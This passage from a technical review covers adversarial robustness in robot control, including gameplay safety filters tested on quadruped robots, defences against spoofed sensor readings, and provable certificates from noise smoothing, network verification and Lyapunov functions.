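Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two real robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. The filter supervised a hand-designed walking controller, while the backup and the adversary were neural networks. A person tugged the robot with a rope attached to a force meter. The team also tested the S40 on uneven ground with a slope and two foam mounds, although the filter was trained only on flat ground.

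| S40 controller | Tugging: runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Tugs withstood, up to about 55 N | Uneven ground: runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking controller alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| With a filter based on the learned V | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 |
| With the gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter, the weakest tug that toppled the S40 peaked at 52.7 newtons, just above the 50 newtons used in training. This is consistent with a margin of 50 newtons, but a person pulling a rope is a weak adversary. The filter also increased the average time for a successful crossing of the uneven ground from 16 seconds to 41.

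On the Go2, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs. The robot fell in all 10 runs with the hand-designed controller alone, but stayed up in 7 with the manufacturer's walking controller. The filtered robot failed only at tugs above 104 newtons and withstood one tug of 215 newtons. So the filter made a poor walking controller about as robust as a good commercial one, but this test doesn't show how much the filter would improve the commercial one.

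The team also measured how hard a pull the S40's controllers could withstand from different directions. The backup trained against an adversary withstood 100 to 150 newtons, compared with 43 to 72 newtons for one trained with domain randomisation. A simple controller that holds a fixed crouch withstood 140 to 174 newtons, but it can't replace the learned backup because the robot first has to get into the crouch.

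In simulation, the team trained a new adversary against each finished controller and ran 1,000 trials for each pairing. With the gameplay filter, the robot stayed safe in 84% to 89% of trials under random forces, 35% to 45% under adversaries trained against other controllers, and only 3% under the adversary trained against the filter itself. If that adversary kept to the 50-newton limit, as the setup implies, forces of 50 newtons or less can make the simulated robot fail from most of these starting states, a weakness that the rope tests didn't reveal.

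Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the filter should not be in sole charge of a system where a failure would be catastrophic, partly because training is not guaranteed to find the worst adversary. *MADR* (2025) adds that ISAACS can be unstable or need too much data in complex tasks, and proposes guiding the training with a planner that computes its moves from a model. *MAGICS* (2024) instead updates the networks with the Stackelberg approach described earlier. In a hardware demonstration, the MAGICS backup controller kept a Go2 upright for 25 seconds under tugs that peaked above 120 newtons, and it was more robust than the ISAACS version.

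A filter that only prevents failure may also stop the robot from completing its task. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested this with a Go2 that had to jump a 25 cm gap, on hardware and in 1,000 simulated runs with adversarial pushes of up to 30 newtons. A filter that only avoided falls rarely let the robot complete the jump. One that also aimed for the far side often got it across, but the robot could still fall on landing. The paper's own filter requires the robot to cross, land and then stay safe, and it succeeded significantly more often than the other two.

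### Training for the task and safety together

With a separate filter, the task policy may keep proposing actions that the filter has to reject. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, train the task policy to respect the safe set from the start. Their method, DRAC, trains four policies together:

- a task policy, which seeks reward
- a safety policy, which stays as far from failure as possible
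- an adversary that tries to lower the reward
- an adversary that tries to cause a safety violation

Inside the safe set, the task policy seeks the highest reward it can get under attack, using only actions that keep the robot in the set. Outside the set, some violation is unavoidable against the worst adversary, so the task policy gives up on reward and imitates the safety policy. In practice, training maximises

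E( Q(x, u, a₁) + λ(x) × Q_h(x, u, a₂) )

Q estimates future reward under the reward adversary's disturbance a₁. Q_h estimates how close the system will come to failure under the safety adversary's disturbance a₂. The weight λ(x) depends on the state and grows large outside the safe set, so safety outweighs reward there. The safe training methods described earlier use a single weight and limit the average cost, whereas DRAC is designed to keep every step safe.

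Li and colleagues proved that the underlying procedure converges to the best task and safety policies when the numbers of states and actions are finite. They tested the neural network version, which only approximates this procedure, on a simulated cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker. DRAC was safe without an adversary and under both types of attack. Two existing safe training methods were safe only without an adversary, and a version of RARL with a bonus for staying safe broke the limits heavily even without an adversary.

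A version of DRAC without the reward adversary was also safe in every test but earned considerably less reward. Safety therefore came from training against the safety adversary, and the reward adversary mainly improved performance.

All the attacks came from the adversaries that had trained with DRAC. These adversaries had not specialised in attacking the other methods, which makes those methods' failures more convincing. But DRAC might do much worse against adversaries it had not trained with, as the gameplay filter did when it dropped to 3%.

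### When the filter receives false readings

The filters above all rely on an accurate estimate of the robot's state. If a false reading makes a wall look further away, the policy keeps the robot moving and the monitor does not override it, because both use the same wrong distance. The 2020 study shifted the robot's true position and the Princeton group applied physical disturbances, so their results provide little evidence about observation attacks.

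An attacker can also trigger the backup when there is no danger by falsifying sensor readings. This could repeatedly stop a delivery robot without defeating the filter. A false tilt reading could even make the backup topple a walking robot.

Running the filter on a separate computer doesn't solve this problem. Nguyen and colleagues did this, but their robot sent its own state estimate to that computer over a wireless link about 3.5 times a second. An attacker who controlled the link could falsify the estimate or change the filter's reply so that the robot kept following the unsafe policy.

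Nguyen and colleagues suggest handling moderate estimation errors by counting more states as failures and allowing for a wider range of disturbances. For larger errors, they point to filters that account for what the robot doesn't know. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), for example, includes the robot's changing uncertainty in the safety game along with its physical motion. But Schott and colleagues warn that safety shields suit uncertainties that are known and easy to measure, which a hidden attacker's false readings are not.

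### Allowing for measurement error

Control barrier functions make the allowance for measurement error explicit. A barrier function h(x) is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter limits how fast it can shrink:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state)

If h is the distance to a wall and γ is 0.1, a robot 1 m away must be at least 0.9 m away after one step and 0.81 m away after two, so it can approach the wall but never reach it. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal, which lets it slow a robot down without taking over completely.

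When sensor readings may be false, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) requires the chosen action to meet the condition for every state the robot could plausibly be in. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall and sets its speed every 0.1 seconds. With γ = 0.1, its speed in metres per second may not exceed its distance from the wall in metres. If the sensor reads 0.5 m and is accurate, the drone may fly at 0.5 m/s. If the reading could be wrong by 0.2 m in either direction, the wall may be only 0.3 m away, so the limit drops to 0.3 m/s. The drone slows to a halt as the reading approaches 0.2 m, when the wall could be up to 0.4 m away. It is safe from errors of up to 0.2 m, but it can't reliably do a job that requires it to get closer than 0.4 m.

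An attacker who controls a sensor isn't bound by a limit of 0.2 m. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) therefore combines several sensors and assumes that the attacker controls only some of them. If one distance sensor reads 5 m and another reads 1 m, and either could be false, the filter has to choose an action that is safe at both distances. The attacker can slow the drone down but can't make it hit the wall. With a third sensor, and still only one under attack, the two genuine readings would match, so the filter could identify the false one.

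The filter also allows for ordinary noise in the sensors that are not under attack, but its safety guarantee depends on a bound on that noise. The paper reports that the method worked on a drone in both simulation and experiments, using a simplified model of the drone's motion. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems whose controllers receive sensor readings at intervals.

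The number of plausible explanations can grow quickly. If an attacker may control any three of 10 sensors, there are 120 possible combinations of false sensors. Walking robots are also difficult because engineers have no general method for constructing a barrier function. Hsu and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail when the motors reach their limits. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial reinforcement learning to construct barrier functions instead of designing them by hand.

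Extra sensors help only if the attacker can't falsify all their readings in the same way. Somebody with full control of a humanoid's main computer, as in the Unitree G1 EDU case, could alter every reading that passes through it. A second tilt sensor would protect the robot from that attacker only if its readings could reach the filter, and the filter's commands could reach the motors, without passing through the compromised computer.

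## Proved limits on the harm an attack can do

Most of the defences described so far are considered robust because the attacks tried against them failed. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can push a chosen quantity past a specified bound. It gives a lower bound on the safety margin, whereas a successful attack gives an upper bound. The earlier proofs about lost reward and safety cost are also certificates, but their bounds are too loose to ensure a robot's safety.

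### What a certificate assumes

Every certificate covers a particular attack channel, so a robot certified against false tilt readings may still fall when somebody pushes it. The certificate also assumes a limit on the attack, which may apply to each false reading or to their total over a run. Many proofs also need a model of how the robot moves, and they apply to the real robot only as far as the model matches it. Proofs that use random trials hold with a stated confidence, often 95%.

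The simplest certificates prove that, for a single decision, the policy picks the same action for every permitted false reading. If this is true at every step of a run, the attack has no effect. If the proof fails at one step, the robot may end up in states that nobody has checked, and the damage is no longer limited by the proof. A certificate for a whole run can still hold despite some wrong actions, as long as the final result stays within the bound.

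### Adding random noise to the readings

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a whole-run certificate by adding fresh random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The engineer first runs the robot many times without an attack and measures the probability p of success. If B is the attack's total size over the run (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), the certificate is

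probability of success under attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose the robot succeeds in 99% of runs with noise of 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so an attack with a total size of 0.2 lowers this number to 1.33 and leaves a guaranteed success rate of about 91%. The guarantee drops to 63% for a total size of 0.4 and to 25% for 0.6.

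A robot that makes only one decision shows where the formula comes from. Suppose it succeeds if its noisy reading is less than 0.465 above the true value. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, this happens 99% of the time. An attacker who adds 0.2 to the reading reduces the margin to 0.265, and the success rate falls to 91%, exactly the value the formula gives.

In a longer run, the attacker can adapt. The robot's actions reveal something about the noise in its earlier readings, and the attacker can use this to choose the next false reading. The standard proof for image classifiers doesn't cover such an attacker, but Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting can't lower the robot's success rate below the formula's value. In the worst case, the attacker does just as well by using the whole budget on one number in the first reading. The one-decision robot's success rate can fall exactly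 to the bound, so improving the formula would require facts about the particular robot.

"Success" can be any yes-or-no outcome of a run, so the formula could also give an upper limit on the probability of a fall. The method requires many runs under realistic conditions but no equations of motion, and the noise adds almost nothing to the computing time. The proof assumes that the attacker can't rewrite the robot's memory of past readings, but someone with root access might be able to.

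### How the noise certificate compares with attacks

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two simple simulated machines (a cart that balances a pole and a car that has to climb a hill) and on the Atari games Pong and Freeway. They ran each smoothed policy 10,000 times. They also wrote an attack that saves its budget for steps where a wrong action would lower the score a lot. On the pole and in a single round of Pong, ordinary policies under this attack scored below the minimum guaranteed for the smoothed policies under any attack of the same size. The pole result is close to a safety guarantee, because the policy earns one point for each step the pole stays up.

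The smoothed policies also withstood attacks well beyond their certified budgets. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certified bound was too loose or the attack too weak. An attacker can estimate a smoothed policy's average response but can't predict the noise it will draw at the next step.

The certificate fails on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The proof allows for one early error ruining everything that follows, but an error in one round hardly affects the next. The same problem arises with a robot that repeats a short task all day.

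The budget per step also shrinks as runs get longer. An attacker who spreads a total of 0.2 evenly over 1,000 steps has only about 0.006 per step. To keep the 91% guarantee against an error of 0.02 at every step, σ would have to be 0.63, about 32 times the error.

The attack that unbalanced the real ANYmal robot falsified three angles by up to 3 degrees each, 50 times a second, so its total size over one second can reach 37 degrees. A guarantee of 91% against this attack would require noise of 37 degrees, and no walking controller is likely to succeed in 99% of runs with tilt readings that poor. If a controller did succeed in 99% of runs with noise of 3 degrees, the same guarantee would cover errors of about 0.24 degrees per angle over one second, or 0.05 degrees over 20 seconds, both far below the attack's 3 degrees.

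### CROP and the search through possible actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, developed certificates for both single decisions and whole runs. For a single decision, their policy averages its estimate of future reward over many noisy copies of the reading and then takes the best action. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The action stays the same under any attack smaller than

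σ/2 × ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

With σ = 0.2, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, this is 0.059. More noise increases the first factor but usually brings the two averages closer together, so the best amount of noise depends on the task.

In Pong, this limit rises as the ball approaches the policy's paddle and drops when the ball is out of play. All actions are then about equally good, so an attacker can easily change the action but gains little by it. A proof that requires every action to stay the same therefore often fails when a changed action would do little harm.

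One of CROP's whole-run certificates uses a budget ε for each of H steps. It proves that the median reward under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile of the rewards without an attack:

percentile = Φ( −ε√H / σ )

For 500 steps, σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this is the 13th percentile. Doubling ε lowers it to about the first percentile, so the guarantee is almost as low as the worst unattacked runs.

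Another certificate comes from searching through every action an attack could cause at each step, using a simulator without randomness. The lowest reward found is the bound. Over a wide range of attack budgets, this bound equaled the reward under a real attack, which means the attack had found the worst case. In simulated highway driving, however, some policies had a clear gap between the bound and the reward under attack. The search took between a few hours and five days, and it covered only ten steps on the highway and pole tasks.

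Averaging over 10,000 noisy copies took 2 to 9 seconds per decision on the team's graphics cards, but ANYmal has only 0.02 seconds for each decision. Using fewer copies would be faster but would weaken the proof.

Later work has tried to reduce the performance lost to noise. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have both larger certified limits and high reward, though only for tasks with a fixed list of actions. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports smoothed policies with better certificates and higher reward under attack than earlier ones. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor the CROP team tested a physical robot. Their largest inputs were game images, which had 7,056 pixels each in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

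### Bounds on what the network can output

A verifier can also compute limits on the network's outputs directly from its weights, as WocaR does. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the small example of ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so ReLU(2x − 1) is between 0 and 1, and the output is between 3 and 4.

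The verifier can then pass the range of actions through the equations of motion to get a range of next states, and repeat this for each time step. If none of these ranges includes an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the period the calculation covers.

The ranges tend to widen over time. Part of the widening is real, because the attacker adds a new error at every step. The rest comes from treating related quantities as if they were independent. In the toy tilt model from the first section, the controller removes a tenth of the tilt at each step:

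new tilt = tilt − 0.1 × tilt + disturbance

If the tilt is between −10 and 10 degrees, the correction is between −1 and 1 degree. A plain interval calculation allows a tilt of 10 degrees to be paired with a correction that adds another degree, which this controller would never do. This error compounds at every step. The table assumes that the robot starts upright and that the disturbance is at most 1 degree per step.

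| Time | Largest possible tilt | Limit from plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (0.2 s) | 6.5° | 15.9° |
| 25 steps (0.5 s) | 9.3° | 98° |
| 50 steps (1 s) | 9.9° | 1,164° |

The verifier α,β-CROWN reduces this problem by writing each limit as a linear formula in the original input. It can then combine tilt − 0.1 × tilt into 0.9 × tilt. Some looseness remains wherever a function bends, as ReLU does at zero. If the limits are still too wide for a proof, the verifier splits the range of inputs into smaller ranges and recalculates the limits for each, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics card.

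Splitting takes far more computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of every input produces 4 smaller regions for a system with two inputs, but 281 trillion for the 48 inputs of ANYmal's simpler controller. A verifier doesn't have to split every input, but *Hyperlyve* (2026) notes that complete searches of this kind often require too much computation for complex systems with many dimensions.

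### Certifying safety on simulated roads

The noise certificates in these experiments limit the loss of reward, but a car can lose reward by driving slowly, without crashing. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) certified safety directly in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*. They argue that attacks are rare, and that during one, avoiding a crash matters far more than driving efficiently.

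Their simulated car uses one network to estimate the positions of other vehicles from an image and a second to choose an action. For a given limit on the change to each pixel, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the range of positions that the first network could report.
2. List every action the second network could choose for positions in that range.
3. Simulate each of those actions and repeat the process from each new state.

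If the controlled vehicle avoids collisions and stays more than one unit of distance from other vehicles in every branch, the budget is safe for that stretch of driving. The method then tries the next larger budget on a fixed list.

Each simulated action leads to one exact state, so ranges don't widen from step to step, but the number of branches can grow. With five actions per step, there are about 30 billion possible sequences of 15 actions. In the experiments, the search had to examine less than 0.001% of the full tree at that length, because an attacker with a small budget can cause only a few of the possible actions.

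If step 2 lists exactly the actions an attack could cause, the certified budget is at most one increment below the true margin. Any further gap comes from actions that the output bounds allow but no attack could cause.

The team tested one-way traffic, two-way traffic and a motorway exit, over 5, 10 and 15 steps. Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training produced policies with meaningful safety certificates. Those cars may still have been safe, since the output bounds may have been too loose to prove it. The most consistent method trained both networks together against worst-case bounds and also penalised errors in the estimated positions under attack. The adversarial training used budgets of up to 3/255 per pixel. The main comparison was between training methods and didn't include attacks just above the certified budgets, so it is unknown how far those budgets are from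 the true margins.

The proof requires a known starting state and a simulator that predicts the result of every action without randomness. In the one-way scenario, the other vehicles kept a constant speed. If a real driver braked unexpectedly, the car would enter a state outside the tree.

### Proofs of stability

A Lyapunov certificate avoids long calculations by proving something about a single step that then applies forever. It uses a function V that behaves like stored energy:

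V = 0 at the target state, and V > 0 everywhere else

V(next state) < V(present state)

Suppose the second condition holds at every state where V is below some value c. A robot that starts in this region can't leave it, because V would have to rise, so the same proof applies at every step. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the robot returns to its target.

The basic certificate assumes accurate readings and no disturbance. It still covers a single push that moves the robot to another state inside the region and then stops. To cover a continuing attack, the controller must lower V at each step by more than the attacker can raise it. In the toy model, V can be the size of the tilt. At 20 degrees the controller removes 2 degrees per step, so a robot that starts within 20 degrees stays there under any disturbance of up to 2 degrees per step. A constant disturbance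 of 2.1 degrees per step eventually tilts it by nearly 21 degrees. There is therefore no gap between the certified budget and the smallest successful attack in this model, but there usually is one for a neural network.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a neural network for V alongside the controller. They first train the controller to copy a standard linear controller, then train V to fit that controller, and finally train the two together while searching for states in which V fails to fall. Because the search can miss such states, a verifier divides the region into boxes and computes an upper limit on the change in V for each box. The proof is complete if every limit is below zero.

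The verifier has to leave out a small area around the target, where the decrease in V shrinks towards zero, so the proof can show that the system gets close to the target but not that it settles there exactly. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also enlarged the certified region without retraining, by checking one ring after another around it. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system, both with known equations of motion.

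*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes a similar method for systems that move in continuous time. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) learns the controller from data rather than from known equations. A verifier confirmed its certificate for a simulated iron ball held up by a magnet, a system with three state variables. The region where V fell was larger than the certified region, so the ball can probably recover from more starting states than the proof covers. None of these certificates accounted for an attacker, so their regions can't be compared with the budgets of successful attacks.

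### Certifying against the worst runs

An average can hide rare disasters even when it comes with a proof. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* therefore gives extra weight to bad runs. It replaces average reward with

utility = (1/β) × ln E( e^(β × total reward) )

where β is negative. As β approaches zero, the utility approaches the ordinary average. Suppose a robot earns 10 points in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Its average is 9, but its utility is 7.5 at β = −0.2 and 3.8 at β = −0.6. A robot that always earns 7 has a utility of 7 at every β, so it ranks second by average and first at β = −0.6.

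A guaranteed utility also limits how often very bad runs can happen:

share of runs with reward r or less ≤ e^(β × (utility − r))

With a utility of 3.8 at β = −0.6, at most about 10% of runs can end with 0 points or fewer. The certificate still measures reward, so it protects against unsafe events only if their reward is low enough.

The method adds noise to the readings, as Kumar and colleagues do. It extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which bounds average reward by optimisation. An attack changes how likely each possible run is. The method finds the lowest utility among all probability distributions within a certain distance of the unattacked one. This set includes everything the attacker can achieve, and usually more, so the method doesn't need to examine each attack. The optimisation has only two unknowns, and sampled runs with a safety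 allowance give a result with 99% confidence.

If the budget ε limits the sum of the absolute changes to the readings, the distance is

2Φ( ε / 2σ ) − 1

In the calculation, the attacker can move at most this share of probability from good runs to bad ones. The next table gives the share for each of the paper's three test systems.

| Test system | Noise σ | Share at ε = 0.1 | Share at ε = 0.5 | Share at ε = 1 |
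|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.05 | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.2 | 20% | 79% | 99% |
| Machine replacement | 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 68% |

The experiments used budgets from 0 to 1. For the lander, most of that range gives the hypothetical attacker almost complete control, so the guarantee is close to the worst outcome in the sampled runs. At ε = 0.1, a lander that succeeded in 99% of runs would be guaranteed a 31% success rate by this measure and 63% by Kumar and colleagues' formula. For budgets that limit the sum of squares, the paper uses a tighter measure of distance.

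The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. The paper's justification is that an early error affects everything that follows, but on a real robot an attacker might do more harm by waiting for a critical moment. Kumar and colleagues' proof supports the assumption better, since it covers attackers who wait and adapt, and the worst case among these attacks is equivalent to an attack on the first observation.

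Training with a moderately negative β generally raised the certified bounds, especially at larger budgets. For the lander, evaluated by average reward, the bounds improved as the training β decreased from −0.3 to −0.7, then worsened at −0.8.

The machine replacement task suggests why. A machine wears out over ten levels, and the policy loses 2 points for maintenance, or 5 if the machine has reached the last level. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading is less likely to delay maintenance until the last level. At −0.8 the policy repairs so early that it loses more points through extra maintenance than it saves by avoiding late repairs. Cars that drove further below the speed limit were safer under attack for a similar reason.

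The experiments compared certificates with each other and not with actual attacks, so they don't show how close the bounds are to the true worst case. All three systems were simulated, and the most complex was the lander.

### From the model to the robot

The controllers in these proofs are much simpler than those of walking robots. The car in the safety certificate chooses from a short list of actions, and the iron ball has three state variables. ANYmal's field-tested controller takes 341 numbers as input and sets 12 joint targets, each of which can take any value in a range. A search over a short list of actions can't be applied directly to such a robot. The robot's motion also changes abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground.

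A proof for a physical robot also has to account for errors in the model. One of the benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is to prove the stability of a neural controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The benchmark uses a second neural network, instead of equations, to approximate the drone's motion, so a proof applies only to that approximation. To extend the proof to the real drone, an engineer would have to find a limit on the network's prediction error and include that error in the proof as an additional disturbance.
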